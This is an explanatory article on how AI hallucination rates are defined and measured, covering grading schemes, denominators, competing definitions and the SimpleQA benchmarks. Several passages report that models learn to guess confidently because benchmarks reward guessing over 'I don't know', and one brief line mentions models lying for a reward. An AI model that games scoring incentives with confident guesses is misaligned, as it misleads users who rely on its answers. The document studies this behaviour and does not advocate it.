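# Defining and Measuring AI Hallucination Rates, With and Without Cited Sources

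## What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a language model states confidently. For example, a chatbot might give the wrong birthday for a minor novelist as confidently as it would give Einstein's. A hallucination rate is a percentage that measures how often this happens. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and independent testers use them to rank models.

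Published hallucination rates for the GPT-5 family of models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, range from about 1% to 81% because they measure different things.

### How a model produces an answer

During pretraining, developers run a language model over an enormous body of writing and adjust it until it predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) well. When someone types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this loop consults a store of facts. The model produces a correct date because training made that date more probable than the alternatives.

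This works well for anything with a pattern. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent rules, and errors there disappear as models grow, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers. But arbitrary facts such as birthdays can't be worked out from other facts, and the training text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can work out a birthday from a photograph. For a little-known person, a model may have learned that the answer is a day and a month, but almost nothing about which ones.

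Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that post, derived a floor under errors of this kind. They count the patternless facts that occur exactly once in the training data and divide by the number of training examples. Call the result s. Alan Turing used the same quantity to estimate how much a sample has missed: if many things in it turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. For a model fresh from pretraining, the floor holds with at least 99% probability:

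error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. Suppose s is 20% and N is 100 million. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so the lower bound is roughly 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small because pretraining pushes it towards zero.

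The result covers only pretraining and assumes facts with no pattern. A model can get below the floor by answering "I don't know", and later stages of training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the way they are usually tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests) they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. A random date, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. This part of their argument is based on incentives rather than on a training experiment.

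A language model produces remembered answers and guesses by the same process and in the same prose. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because he was born in the autumn. Each reply on its own looks just like a correct one, and only the differences between them showed that the model was guessing.

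In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), testers asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the answers it gave more often were also more often right. A reader with a single answer can't see how often it would recur. The testers also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

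### The basic vocabulary

A few more terms are needed, and one hypothetical example can illustrate them all. A lighthouse at a place called Tarn Head was first lit in May 1934, and someone asks a model about it.

A *claim* is one statement that a person can check on its own. "It opened in May 1934 and stands 31 metres high" contains two claims, and one may be true while the other is false. A *closed-book* answer comes from the model's training alone, as when the user turns off web search and asks for the opening date. *Retrieval* means fetching documents for the model to use in its answer. For example, the software might find the harbour authority's history page and supply it with the question.

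An *abstention* is an answer in which the model declines or says it does not know, such as "I can't confirm when the lighthouse opened." Abstaining lowers the number of false claims, but a model that declined every question would be useless even though it never hallucinated. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that sorts each response into aligned with the facts, hallucinated or abstained, warns about this and favours "constructive abstention", where the reply directs the user to reliable information. In the Tarn Head case, that might be "I don't know, but the harbour authority should."

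The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether an answer or claim is right, such as a retired harbour master with the records open or a second language model that has the correct date. Simple software can do part of the grading. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses a program to detect refusals by searching for stock phrases meaning that the information is missing or insufficient. This takes little computation, but a refusal in unexpected wording could go undetected and count as a wrong answer.

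### What the grader must decide

The question is in which month and year the lighthouse at Tarn Head opened, and the grader's reference answer is May 1934. The question gets four replies.

- "May 1934."
- "October 1951."
- "1934."
- "I don't know."

The first two replies are easy to grade. "1934" is harder because it is true but does not fully answer the question. If the only grades are right and wrong, it has to be wrong, and so does "I don't know", which then counts the same as a date seventeen years out. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, grades a reply as "not attempted" if it omits part of the answer without contradicting it, so "1934" gets the same grade as "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, adds a separate grade for answers that are accurate but short on detail, which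 "1934" seems to fit. The same reply can therefore count as a failure, an abstention or something in between, depending on the grading scheme.

Hedged replies need a rule as well. Under SimpleQA's rules, a reply that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the model hedges the contradiction. "May 1934, and I think it opened again in 1951, but I'm not sure" would therefore be incorrect if the second date contradicted the reference answer. Jackson and colleagues' instructions to their grader include an example reply that disclaims knowledge and then names two candidates, one of them right, which they grade as "not attempted". Both rules are defensible, but they differ on what counts as a confident answer.

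Even careful grading loses information. "June 1934" and "October 1951" are both marked wrong, though the first is close enough to the correct date for a tourist. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own scheme, which classes every response as correct, incorrect or "I don't know". They call it a "false trichotomy" but defend it as at least better than grading answers only as right or wrong.

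### The four parts of a rate

Every hallucination rate has four parts: a test for failure, a set of questions, a unit and a denominator. Changing any of them can change the percentage, even if the model stays the same.

Testing whether a claim is false can give the opposite result from testing whether it is unsupported. Suppose the software supplies a leaflet on Tarn Head that misprints 1934 as 1943. The answer "1943" is then supported but false, so a grader with an encyclopedia fails it, while a grader with only the leaflet fails the true answer, "1934". The measured rate also depends on how accurate the grader is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and performance document that accompanied the model, reports that people who independently checked claims agreed with a model grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and thought the grader had tended to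 catch more real errors than the people had. That is encouraging, though the developer was evaluating its own grader.

A hallucination rate depends on the mix of famous and obscure subjects in the questions, because a model that is reliable on the Eiffel Tower may be very unreliable on Tarn Head. Some test writers deliberately skew the questions toward ones that models get wrong. Most questions in SimpleQA, for example, qualified only after one of two earlier OpenAI models hallucinated in response. A rate from such a set is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user will get a false answer.

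The unit is what the grader counts, either a whole answer or a single claim. If 1% of a model's claims are false, each answer contains 30 claims, and errors are independent, then about 26% of answers (1 − 0.99³⁰) contain at least one false claim. The same text therefore has a rate of 1% per claim and 26% per answer. Real errors probably cluster, since one wrong assumption can lead to several false claims, and this would lower the 26%. Rates with different units often differ in other ways too. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, the rate per claim includes minor and major errors, while the rate per response includes only responses with at least one major error, so readers can't calculate one rate from the other.

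The divisor is the easiest part to overlook. Say a model takes 100 questions and gets 60 right and 24 wrong, with 16 abstentions and no partial answers. There are three reasonable ways to report the 24 errors:

- Share wrong divides them by all 100 questions and gives 24%.
- Wrong when attempted leaves out the abstentions, divides by 84 and gives about 29%.
- Wrong when not right leaves out the correct answers, divides by 40 and gives 60%.

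Researchers have used the name "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for "share wrong" and separately reports "wrong when attempted" under another name. *MedMemoryBench* divides by all incorrect responses, including refusals, which corresponds to "wrong when not right". Jackson and colleagues also divide by everything that was not right, including partial answers, and the current version of their test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps that definition.

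The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model takes the same 100 questions, gets 90 right and guesses wrongly on the other ten. Its share wrong is 10%, compared with 24% for the first model, but its wrong-when-not-right rate is 100%, compared with 60%. Share wrong is the better measure of how many false answers will reach users. The wrong-when-not-right rate is a better guide to what a model does when it lacks the answer, though a model that almost always has the answer can still score terribly on it.

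### From 1% to over 80%

The two ends of the GPT-5 range can both be correct because they differ in these parts. The low figure, 0.7% to 1.0% across three sets of prompts, is for gpt-5-thinking, the family's reasoning model, with web browsing on. It comes from *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart in OpenAI's system card. The high figure is Jackson and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting.

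| | OpenAI: about 1% | Jackson and colleagues: 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Test for failure | A checking model with web access finds the claim false | The answer contradicts or differs in meaning from the reference answer |
| Questions | Requests for detailed accounts of people, objects and concepts | 6,000 short questions, hard enough to need an expert |
| Unit | Claim | Answer |
| Divisor | All claims checked | All answers that were not right |

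All four parts differ at once, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the gap each part explains. But the direction of some effects is clear. A long account of a well-documented subject contains many easy claims, which enlarge the divisor and so lower the rate. The divisor for the 81% excludes all correct answers, which raises the rate.

The systems tested also differed, since gpt-5-thinking could search the web and Jackson and colleagues allowed no tools. Search is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because OpenAI repeated its claim-by-claim test without web access and the rates for gpt-5-thinking stayed below 4%, as shown in its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports another low figure, 1.4% for GPT-5 on a hallucination leaderboard maintained by the company Vectara. This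 is a "grounded" rate, which concerns whether a text keeps to the material the model was given.

Newer models have not narrowed the range of hallucination rates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5, a 2026 successor, had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, even though it had the highest accuracy of any model on that test at the time. This means that GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not get right, and a partial answer or no answer to the rest, not that 86% of all its answers were wrong.

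## Deciding what counts as a fabricated claim

Researchers disagree about what a grader should compare a claim with to decide whether it is fabricated. Suppose a model states that the last keeper left the lighthouse at Tarn Head in 1988. The grader could check whether that is true, whether a document supplied with the question supports it, whether the model's training data support it, or whether the model gives the same year when asked again. These checks often give different results for out-of-date facts, popular myths and lucky guesses.

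### False about the world

Under a *factuality* test, a claim fails if it is false about the world. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both use this test, with a reference answer as a proxy for the truth. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the test formally. A reply contains a factual hallucination if at least one of its statements is outside the set of all true statements about the world. One of the survey's examples is a reply that gives 2020 as the year Joe Biden became US president. He won the election that year but took office in January 2021.

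*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains models to detect hallucinations, separates claims that established knowledge refutes from claims that nobody can check. A list of pre-trained language models that includes TF-IDF, a word-counting formula, contains a *fact contradiction*, and so would a biography that gives a real novelist the wrong birthday. An invented organisation, or an invented quotation from a real person, is a *fact fabrication*.

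The mathematical paper *Hallucination is Inevitable* uses the broadest version of the test. Its proof assumes a function with exactly one correct output for every input, as Cossio (2025) explains in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from the function's on at least one input. The proof lists every training state of every model, then constructs a function whose correct output for input n differs from whatever state n produces, so no model on the list can be right on every input. This definition counts wrong sums as hallucinations. It also counts "I don't know" as one wherever the function has a different output, so the proof doesn't conflict with Kalai and colleagues' view that a model can avoid errors by abstaining.

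Factuality is probably what most users care about, but someone has to decide what is true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, re-examined TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions, in their hallucination benchmark paper *HalluLens*. They estimate that more than 200 of a model's answers, about a quarter of the test, could have been right even though a standard scoring method marked them wrong. Some of the reference answers were also faulty. One, that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, became false for a while when Thailand decriminalised the drug after the test came out.

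### Unsupported by a supplied document

An older test, which researchers call *faithfulness*, compares the claim only with a document the model was given. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document, even if that part is true. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported.

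Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations into *intrinsic* ones, which misuse material from the source document, and *extrinsic* ones, which add material from elsewhere. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summary that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination. Another summary contained an extrinsic hallucination because it dated the election to 2016, a year that the article never gave. The date was correct, and they call true additions of this kind "factual hallucinations".

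The study paired each of 500 BBC articles with five summaries, four from systems and one by a journalist, and three trained annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. So in 2020 "unsupported" was a fairly good proxy for "false". It is probably a worse one today, because the systems with broad pretraining already had the highest share of true additions, and current models were trained on far more text.

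*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Most later papers follow this wording, which differs slightly from Maynez and colleagues' usage. They classed "former London mayoral candidate", applied to Goldsmith, as intrinsic because the article did not confirm it. If nothing in the article contradicted it either, Ji and colleagues' wording would make it extrinsic. Anyone who reports the two types separately needs to say which definition they used.

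Researchers also disagree on whether adding accurate information that isn't in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues think such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary, much as a good sports report uses knowledge of the game. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are more cautious, because a reader can't verify the extra material from the source. They add that tolerance is very low for summaries and higher for casual conversation. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says that additions may even be necessary in open-ended dialogue, provided they introduce no false facts.

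### Inconsistent with the training data

Bang and colleagues argue that hallucination and factuality are different problems. In their view, a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or the material in the prompt. Suppose someone asks a model in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data end in September 2023, and it answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. The answer is false, because the Paris games had taken place by then, but it is consistent with the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore count it as a factuality error, not a hallucination.

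Distinguishing hallucinations from errors caused by outdated knowledge is useful because the two need different fixes. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure prevents hallucinations but adds nothing to its knowledge. An out-of-date model needs new information, for example through retrieval.

They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine both. Intrinsic means inconsistent with the prompt or unsupported by it, and extrinsic means inconsistent with the training data. The correct "2016" in the election summary is an extrinsic hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' definitions, but seems to be an intrinsic one under these.

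The definition is also lenient, because support from any part of the training data is enough. A model that repeats a falsehood it learned from the web has not hallucinated by this definition. The training data of a large model contain many falsehoods, so almost any common error could be excluded this way. Outside graders usually can't check whether a claim has such support, because they don't have the data.

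Bang and colleagues deal with this by using Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data, assuming that nearly all advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which borrows their tasks, calls this a "documented approximation". For one task, software picks sections of good-quality Wikipedia pages and generates 5,000 short questions from them. A grading model then marks each attempted answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinations. Refusals also count as failures, because the model should know the answer, but they are recorded separately. GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and hallucinated on 45% of those it attempted. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, refused 57% and hallucinated on 27% of those it attempted.

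In practice, the test compares answers with Wikipedia, which contradicts many of the myths that the definition doesn't count as hallucinations. A model that repeated one of these myths would fail, even if thousands of pages in its training data supported it. The test is therefore close to a factuality test that uses an old copy of Wikipedia as the reference. Bang and colleagues' own comparison is consistent with this, since SimpleQA, which they class as a factuality benchmark, ranked models in a similar order.

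### Wrong and unstable

A model that has learned a myth will probably repeat it every time, but one that is guessing may change its answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word *confabulation* for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that affects which words the software picks. For example, when given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

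They exclude consistent errors caused by bad training data, lies a model tells in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that grouping such different mechanisms under one word is unhelpful, and their method would not catch these errors.

The method has three steps. The software collects several replies to the same question, usually ten. It sorts them into groups with the same meaning, putting two replies together if each implies the other. Then it computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the replies are. In the simplest version,

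H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. If all ten replies date the Tarn Head lighthouse to May 1934, H is 0. If four give that date, three give June 1931 and three give October 1951, H is about 1.1. Ten different dates give 2.3, the maximum.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, meaning that a wrong answer would have higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. The best alternative scored 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues tested against every wrong answer, including the stable errors that their method can't detect, so they regard 0.79 as a lower bound for confabulations. The method also raised false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered 1998 in some replies and 1 October 1998 in others. The software put these in different groups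 and predicted a confabulation, although every reply was right.

High entropy shows only that the answers vary. A grader still needs a reference answer to establish that one of them is wrong, so calculating a confabulation rate also requires a factuality test.

### Errors against a stated world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) argues that the rival definitions share one structure. It begins with a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might not, because it is true.

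Their definition has four components:

- The reference world, W, is whatever settles what is true. It could be a document, a database, a chess position or the real world.
- The view, V, is the part of W that the model can see.
- The conflict policy, P, says which source wins when two disagree.
- The truth function, T, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given W and P.

A reply counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that T labels false. The reply in the example is therefore a hallucination if W is the passage about Holmes, but not if W is the real world. The researchers in the example chose different worlds, so they don't need to argue about what "hallucination" means.

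The same formula covers software that acts on a user's behalf. Suppose an assistant told to press "Submit" on a payment page says it is pressing the button, but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". Here W is the page, and the claim that a Submit button exists is false. In artificial worlds such as chess, a program has access to the exact position and can label claims without a human grader or a second language model.

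The formula doesn't specify which reference world, W, to use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no complete reference world exists for general questions, and they recommend a limited, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They also accept that conflict policies can be subjective. A developer testing its own model therefore still chooses W, and a convenient choice can lower the rate. The definition at least requires the developer to state that choice, so readers can object to it.

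The unification is also less complete than the title suggests. The faithfulness test counts a true but unsupported addition to a summary as a hallucination, while Liu and colleagues' formula labels it "unknown" and doesn't count it unless the rules of W specify that the document is complete. Their example of a company's earnings report includes such a rule. But if completeness means that anything missing from the document is false, then the correct "2016" becomes a false statement. Confabulation doesn't fit the formula well either, because the formula examines one reply at a time, and a single reply can't show whether the model would have said something else on another attempt.

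### Nine hard cases

The table applies each test to the same nine claims, and "yes" means the claim counts as a hallucination. Some verdicts come directly from the papers, and others are inferences from their definitions. In the faithfulness column, the model also has an accurate article containing the answer, except where no source contains it. In the last column, W is an up-to-date encyclopedia plus the rules of arithmetic.

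| Claim | False about the world | Unsupported by the document | Inconsistent with training data | Wrong and unstable | False in a stated world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact: "The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo" (said in December 2024) | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the model repeats it | Yes |
| Lucky guess: "May 1934", from a model whose training data lacked the date | No | No | Yes in theory, no in practice | No | No |
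| Popular myth: "People use only 10% of their brains" | Yes | Yes | No in theory, yes in practice | No, if the model repeats it | Yes |
| Wrong sum: "Keepers ran the light from 1934 to 1988, which is 44 years" | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only if the answer varies | Yes |
| Vague wrong answer: "It opened some time in the 1950s" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the answer varies | Yes |
| Hedged wrong guess: "Possibly October 1951, but I'm not sure" | Depends on the hedging rule | Depends on the hedging rule | Depends on the hedging rule | Depends on the hedging rule | Outside the definition |
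| False premise accepted: "Ada Marsh designed the second Tarn Head lighthouse" (there is only one) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the answer varies | Yes, if W rules out a second lighthouse |
| True claim that no source supports: "The first keeper was left-handed" | No, but nobody can confirm it | Yes | Yes | No | No, it is "unknown" |
| Requested fiction: a story about a lighthouse keeper on Mars | No | No | No | No | No |

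People disagree on principle about whether a lucky guess counts as a fabrication. Li and colleagues would count it. They define a "procedural hallucination" as a reply in which every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports any of them, arguing that a model that is right by coincidence will be unreliable next time. That seems correct about the model, but the definition is almost unusable as a grading rule because a lucky "May 1934" is identical to a remembered one.

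Arithmetic errors are hard to classify because a calculation isn't a remembered fact. Xu and colleagues classify flawed reasoning as a contradiction within the output, which makes it a faithfulness error in their scheme. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic reasoning failures but include arithmetic word problems in their experiments. A model that gives a different total each time would be confabulating. HalluLens does not settle the matter, because the training data may contain the rules of subtraction without containing the particular calculation.

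Vague answers can hide how unstable a model's guesses are. A model that would guess 1951, 1954 and 1958 when asked for an exact year can answer "the 1950s" every time, and the entropy of its answers would be zero.

Hedged guesses are the hardest to classify in practice, and SimpleQA's rule of ignoring the hedge is only one option. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and their definition excludes it unless the model offers something more definite, such as "70% likely". Even then, a single estimate is hard to grade, since one wrong answer doesn't refute a 70% estimate. Hedges can also come too late to be much use. When Bang and colleagues asked a Claude model about a plant species they had invented, the model described a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could "confidently provide".

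That plant came from a task built entirely on false premises. The software swaps words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, checks that the result doesn't exist, and asks models to describe it. A second part does the same with invented businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Averaged over the two parts, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 7% of the inventions as real, GPT-4o 42% and a small model from the French company Mistral 86%. These models date from 2024, but the range shows how much a rate can depend on whether the questions include false premises. Graders also need a rule for false premises in the answers. "Ada Marsh designed the second lighthouse" states who designed the lighthouse and assumes that it exists. A grader who checks only the stated part might find no record of Ada Marsh, mark the claim unverifiable, and miss the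 clear error, which is the assumption that there is a second lighthouse.

The papers treat the claim about the left-handed keeper in three different ways. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers as hallucinations, since their questions all have answers in Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues would probably call the claim a fabrication, because it attributes to a real person something that nobody can confirm or disprove. Liu and colleagues label it unknown and don't count it.

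Fiction is the only case on which researchers generally agree. Xu and colleagues explicitly exempt it, Bang and colleagues note that users sometimes want invention, and Maynez and colleagues observe that open-ended writing requires invention.

### What a grader can know about the model

None of the tests shows that a language model had the right answer and made up another, or even that it knew it was guessing. The word "fabricated" might suggest this because, in ordinary English, people who fabricate a story know that it is untrue.

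Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a model's wrong internal picture of the world. They separate these from errors of planning and errors of incentive, where the model may "know" it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident anyway. Their formula, however, refers only to the claims in the reply. One of their examples is a reply that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The reply fails the formula whether the model had learned the wrong name or was uncertain and answered confidently anyway, so a grader can apply the formula without being able to tell which kind of error occurred.

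From the text alone, a grader can establish whether a claim contradicts a reference or lacks support in a document, and whether the reply contains a hedge. Labeling the cause of an error is unreliable. The larger of Xu and colleagues' detectors distinguished hallucinated from sound text 89% of the time on their own test set. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, however, it scored only 36 out of 100 at identifying facts that a model had recalled wrongly and 27 at identifying facts that a model had misinterpreted. It often confused the two types of error, and it often missed them entirely because it lacked the background information needed to detect them.

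Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives some evidence of whether it has a stable underlying belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers as a sign that it has none, which is a reasonable interpretation of the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Consistent answers don't establish that a claim is true, because a model can repeat the same myth every time. They may not reflect a stable belief either, because if the software always picks the most probable next word, even a pure guess will come out much the same each time.

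It is safer to use "fabricated" only to describe how a claim relates to a reference, not what the model knew or intended. Arguing that a model was bluffing requires other evidence, such as repeated samples or a search of the training data.

### Writing a usable definition

A definition for a real test needs to settle at least the following, preferably before anyone sees the model's answers.

1. Name the reference world. "The facts" is too vague. A list of sources, with an order of priority for when they conflict, gives two graders a chance of reaching the same verdict. If the model receives documents, decide whether a true statement from outside them passes. Answers that cite their sources raise further questions about what a citation must support.

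2. Fix a cut-off date. To measure what users receive, use the date on which the model answers. To measure how well the model reproduces what it learned, use the end of its training data. The Tokyo answer fails on the later date and passes on the earlier one. If a test has to serve both purposes, report separately the questions whose answers changed in between.

3. Write a rule for hedges. One option is to fail any wrong answer that the reply puts forward, hedged or not. This is simple, but it treats a cautious model like a reckless one. Another is to count hedged errors separately, which is fairer but requires a list of what counts as a hedge. "I'm not sure, but possibly 1951" should probably be on it, and "I believe it was 1951" probably shouldn't.

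4. Decide what happens to unverifiable claims. Suppose a grader checks 200 claims and finds 170 supported, 12 contradicted and 18 that no source settles. If the 18 count as hallucinations, the rate is 15%. If they count as acceptable, it is 6%, and if the grader drops them from the total it is 6.6%. Reporting the three counts lets readers work out whichever rate they prefer.

The other hard cases need one sentence each, stating whether assumptions count as claims, whether a vague answer can be wrong, whether sums are included, and whether requested fiction is exempt. For a test about Tarn Head, the resulting definition might read as follows.

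> A hallucination is any claim, stated or assumed, that contradicts the harbour authority's published history as it stood on 1 September 2026. If the history doesn't cover a claim, the encyclopedia edition of the same date is the reference. If the two conflict, the history takes precedence. A vague answer is wrong if the true answer falls outside the range it gives. Arithmetic errors count as hallucinations. Wrong answers that express doubt and claims that neither source settles each have a separate count. Fiction that the user asked for does not count.

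Two people should then independently apply the definition to the nine cases and rewrite any rule that leads them to different verdicts. Some disagreement will remain. When Xu and colleagues checked their own test examples against written definitions, with two annotators for each example, the pairs agreed about 81% of the time, even though the annotators had written the definitions themselves. Small changes in a grader's instructions can also change the labels.

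## Scoring short factual questions: SimpleQA and its successors

A definition like the one for Tarn Head is easiest to apply when every question has one short answer, because the grader only has to compare the reply with a reference. But such questions cover a small part of what people ask chatbots to do. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

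### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A human annotator wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites.

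Each question needed a single answer that would stay the same over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered correctly with "Chicago" or "the law firm Sidley & Austin", so the annotator had to ask for the city or the company. To keep the answer from changing, a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

The questions also had to be hard. Annotators graded replies from four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If no reply was incorrect, the annotator had to write a different question. For most of the project, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier and gave small models a chance to score. OpenAI's launch announcement mentions only two models, but the paper gives more detail.

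A question could therefore qualify even if three of the four replies were right. The rule also selects for questions that draw at least one wrong answer, which is narrower than selecting for difficulty. If all four models had said "I don't know", the annotator would have had to discard the question because no reply was incorrect.

To check the answer key, OpenAI gave 1,000 of the questions to a third annotator. The automatic grader marked 56 of this person's answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and decided that 15 were correct, seven were incomplete and six contradicted the annotator's own source. The other 28 exposed problems with the questions. Some questions were ambiguous, such as those asking for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Others had conflicting sources, such as two reputable websites with different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement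 from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues estimate from these 28 cases that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

The true figure could be higher, because Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, and three people who consult the same mistaken article will agree on a wrong answer. Even if the figure is 3%, a model that knew everything could have a measured error rate of up to 3%, so SimpleQA can't reliably separate a model that is wrong 1% of the time from one that is wrong 3%.

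### The F-score and the calibration tests

A ChatGPT model does the grading, using the three grades and the strict rule on hedging described earlier. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its decisions, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two. They then combine the grades into one number, the F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two percentages: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of the questions the model attempted. If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted, then

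F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a model can't get a high F-score by answering only the few questions it is sure of. The scores below are from 2024 and don't describe current models, but they show how the F-score behaves.

| Model (2024) | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 |
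| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same F-score, but GPT-4o mini answered nine in ten questions incorrectly and Claude 3 Haiku two in ten. The F-score is therefore a poor measure of hallucination, although it summarizes knowledge reasonably well.

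The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with the point, show that a model improves its expected F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. Their formula implies a lower threshold. Replacing an abstention with a guess always adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, that threshold was 19%.

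Wei and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by subtracting a fixed penalty, p, for each wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. With p = 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, and none of the models they tested did.

The SimpleQA paper's calibration tests measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Models overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage, but repeating a question and counting how often each answer appeared gave a better measure. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right.

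### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and repaired some of them. The team found many near-duplicates in the original, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A model that had learned one list of these dates could gain almost three percentage points.

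| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
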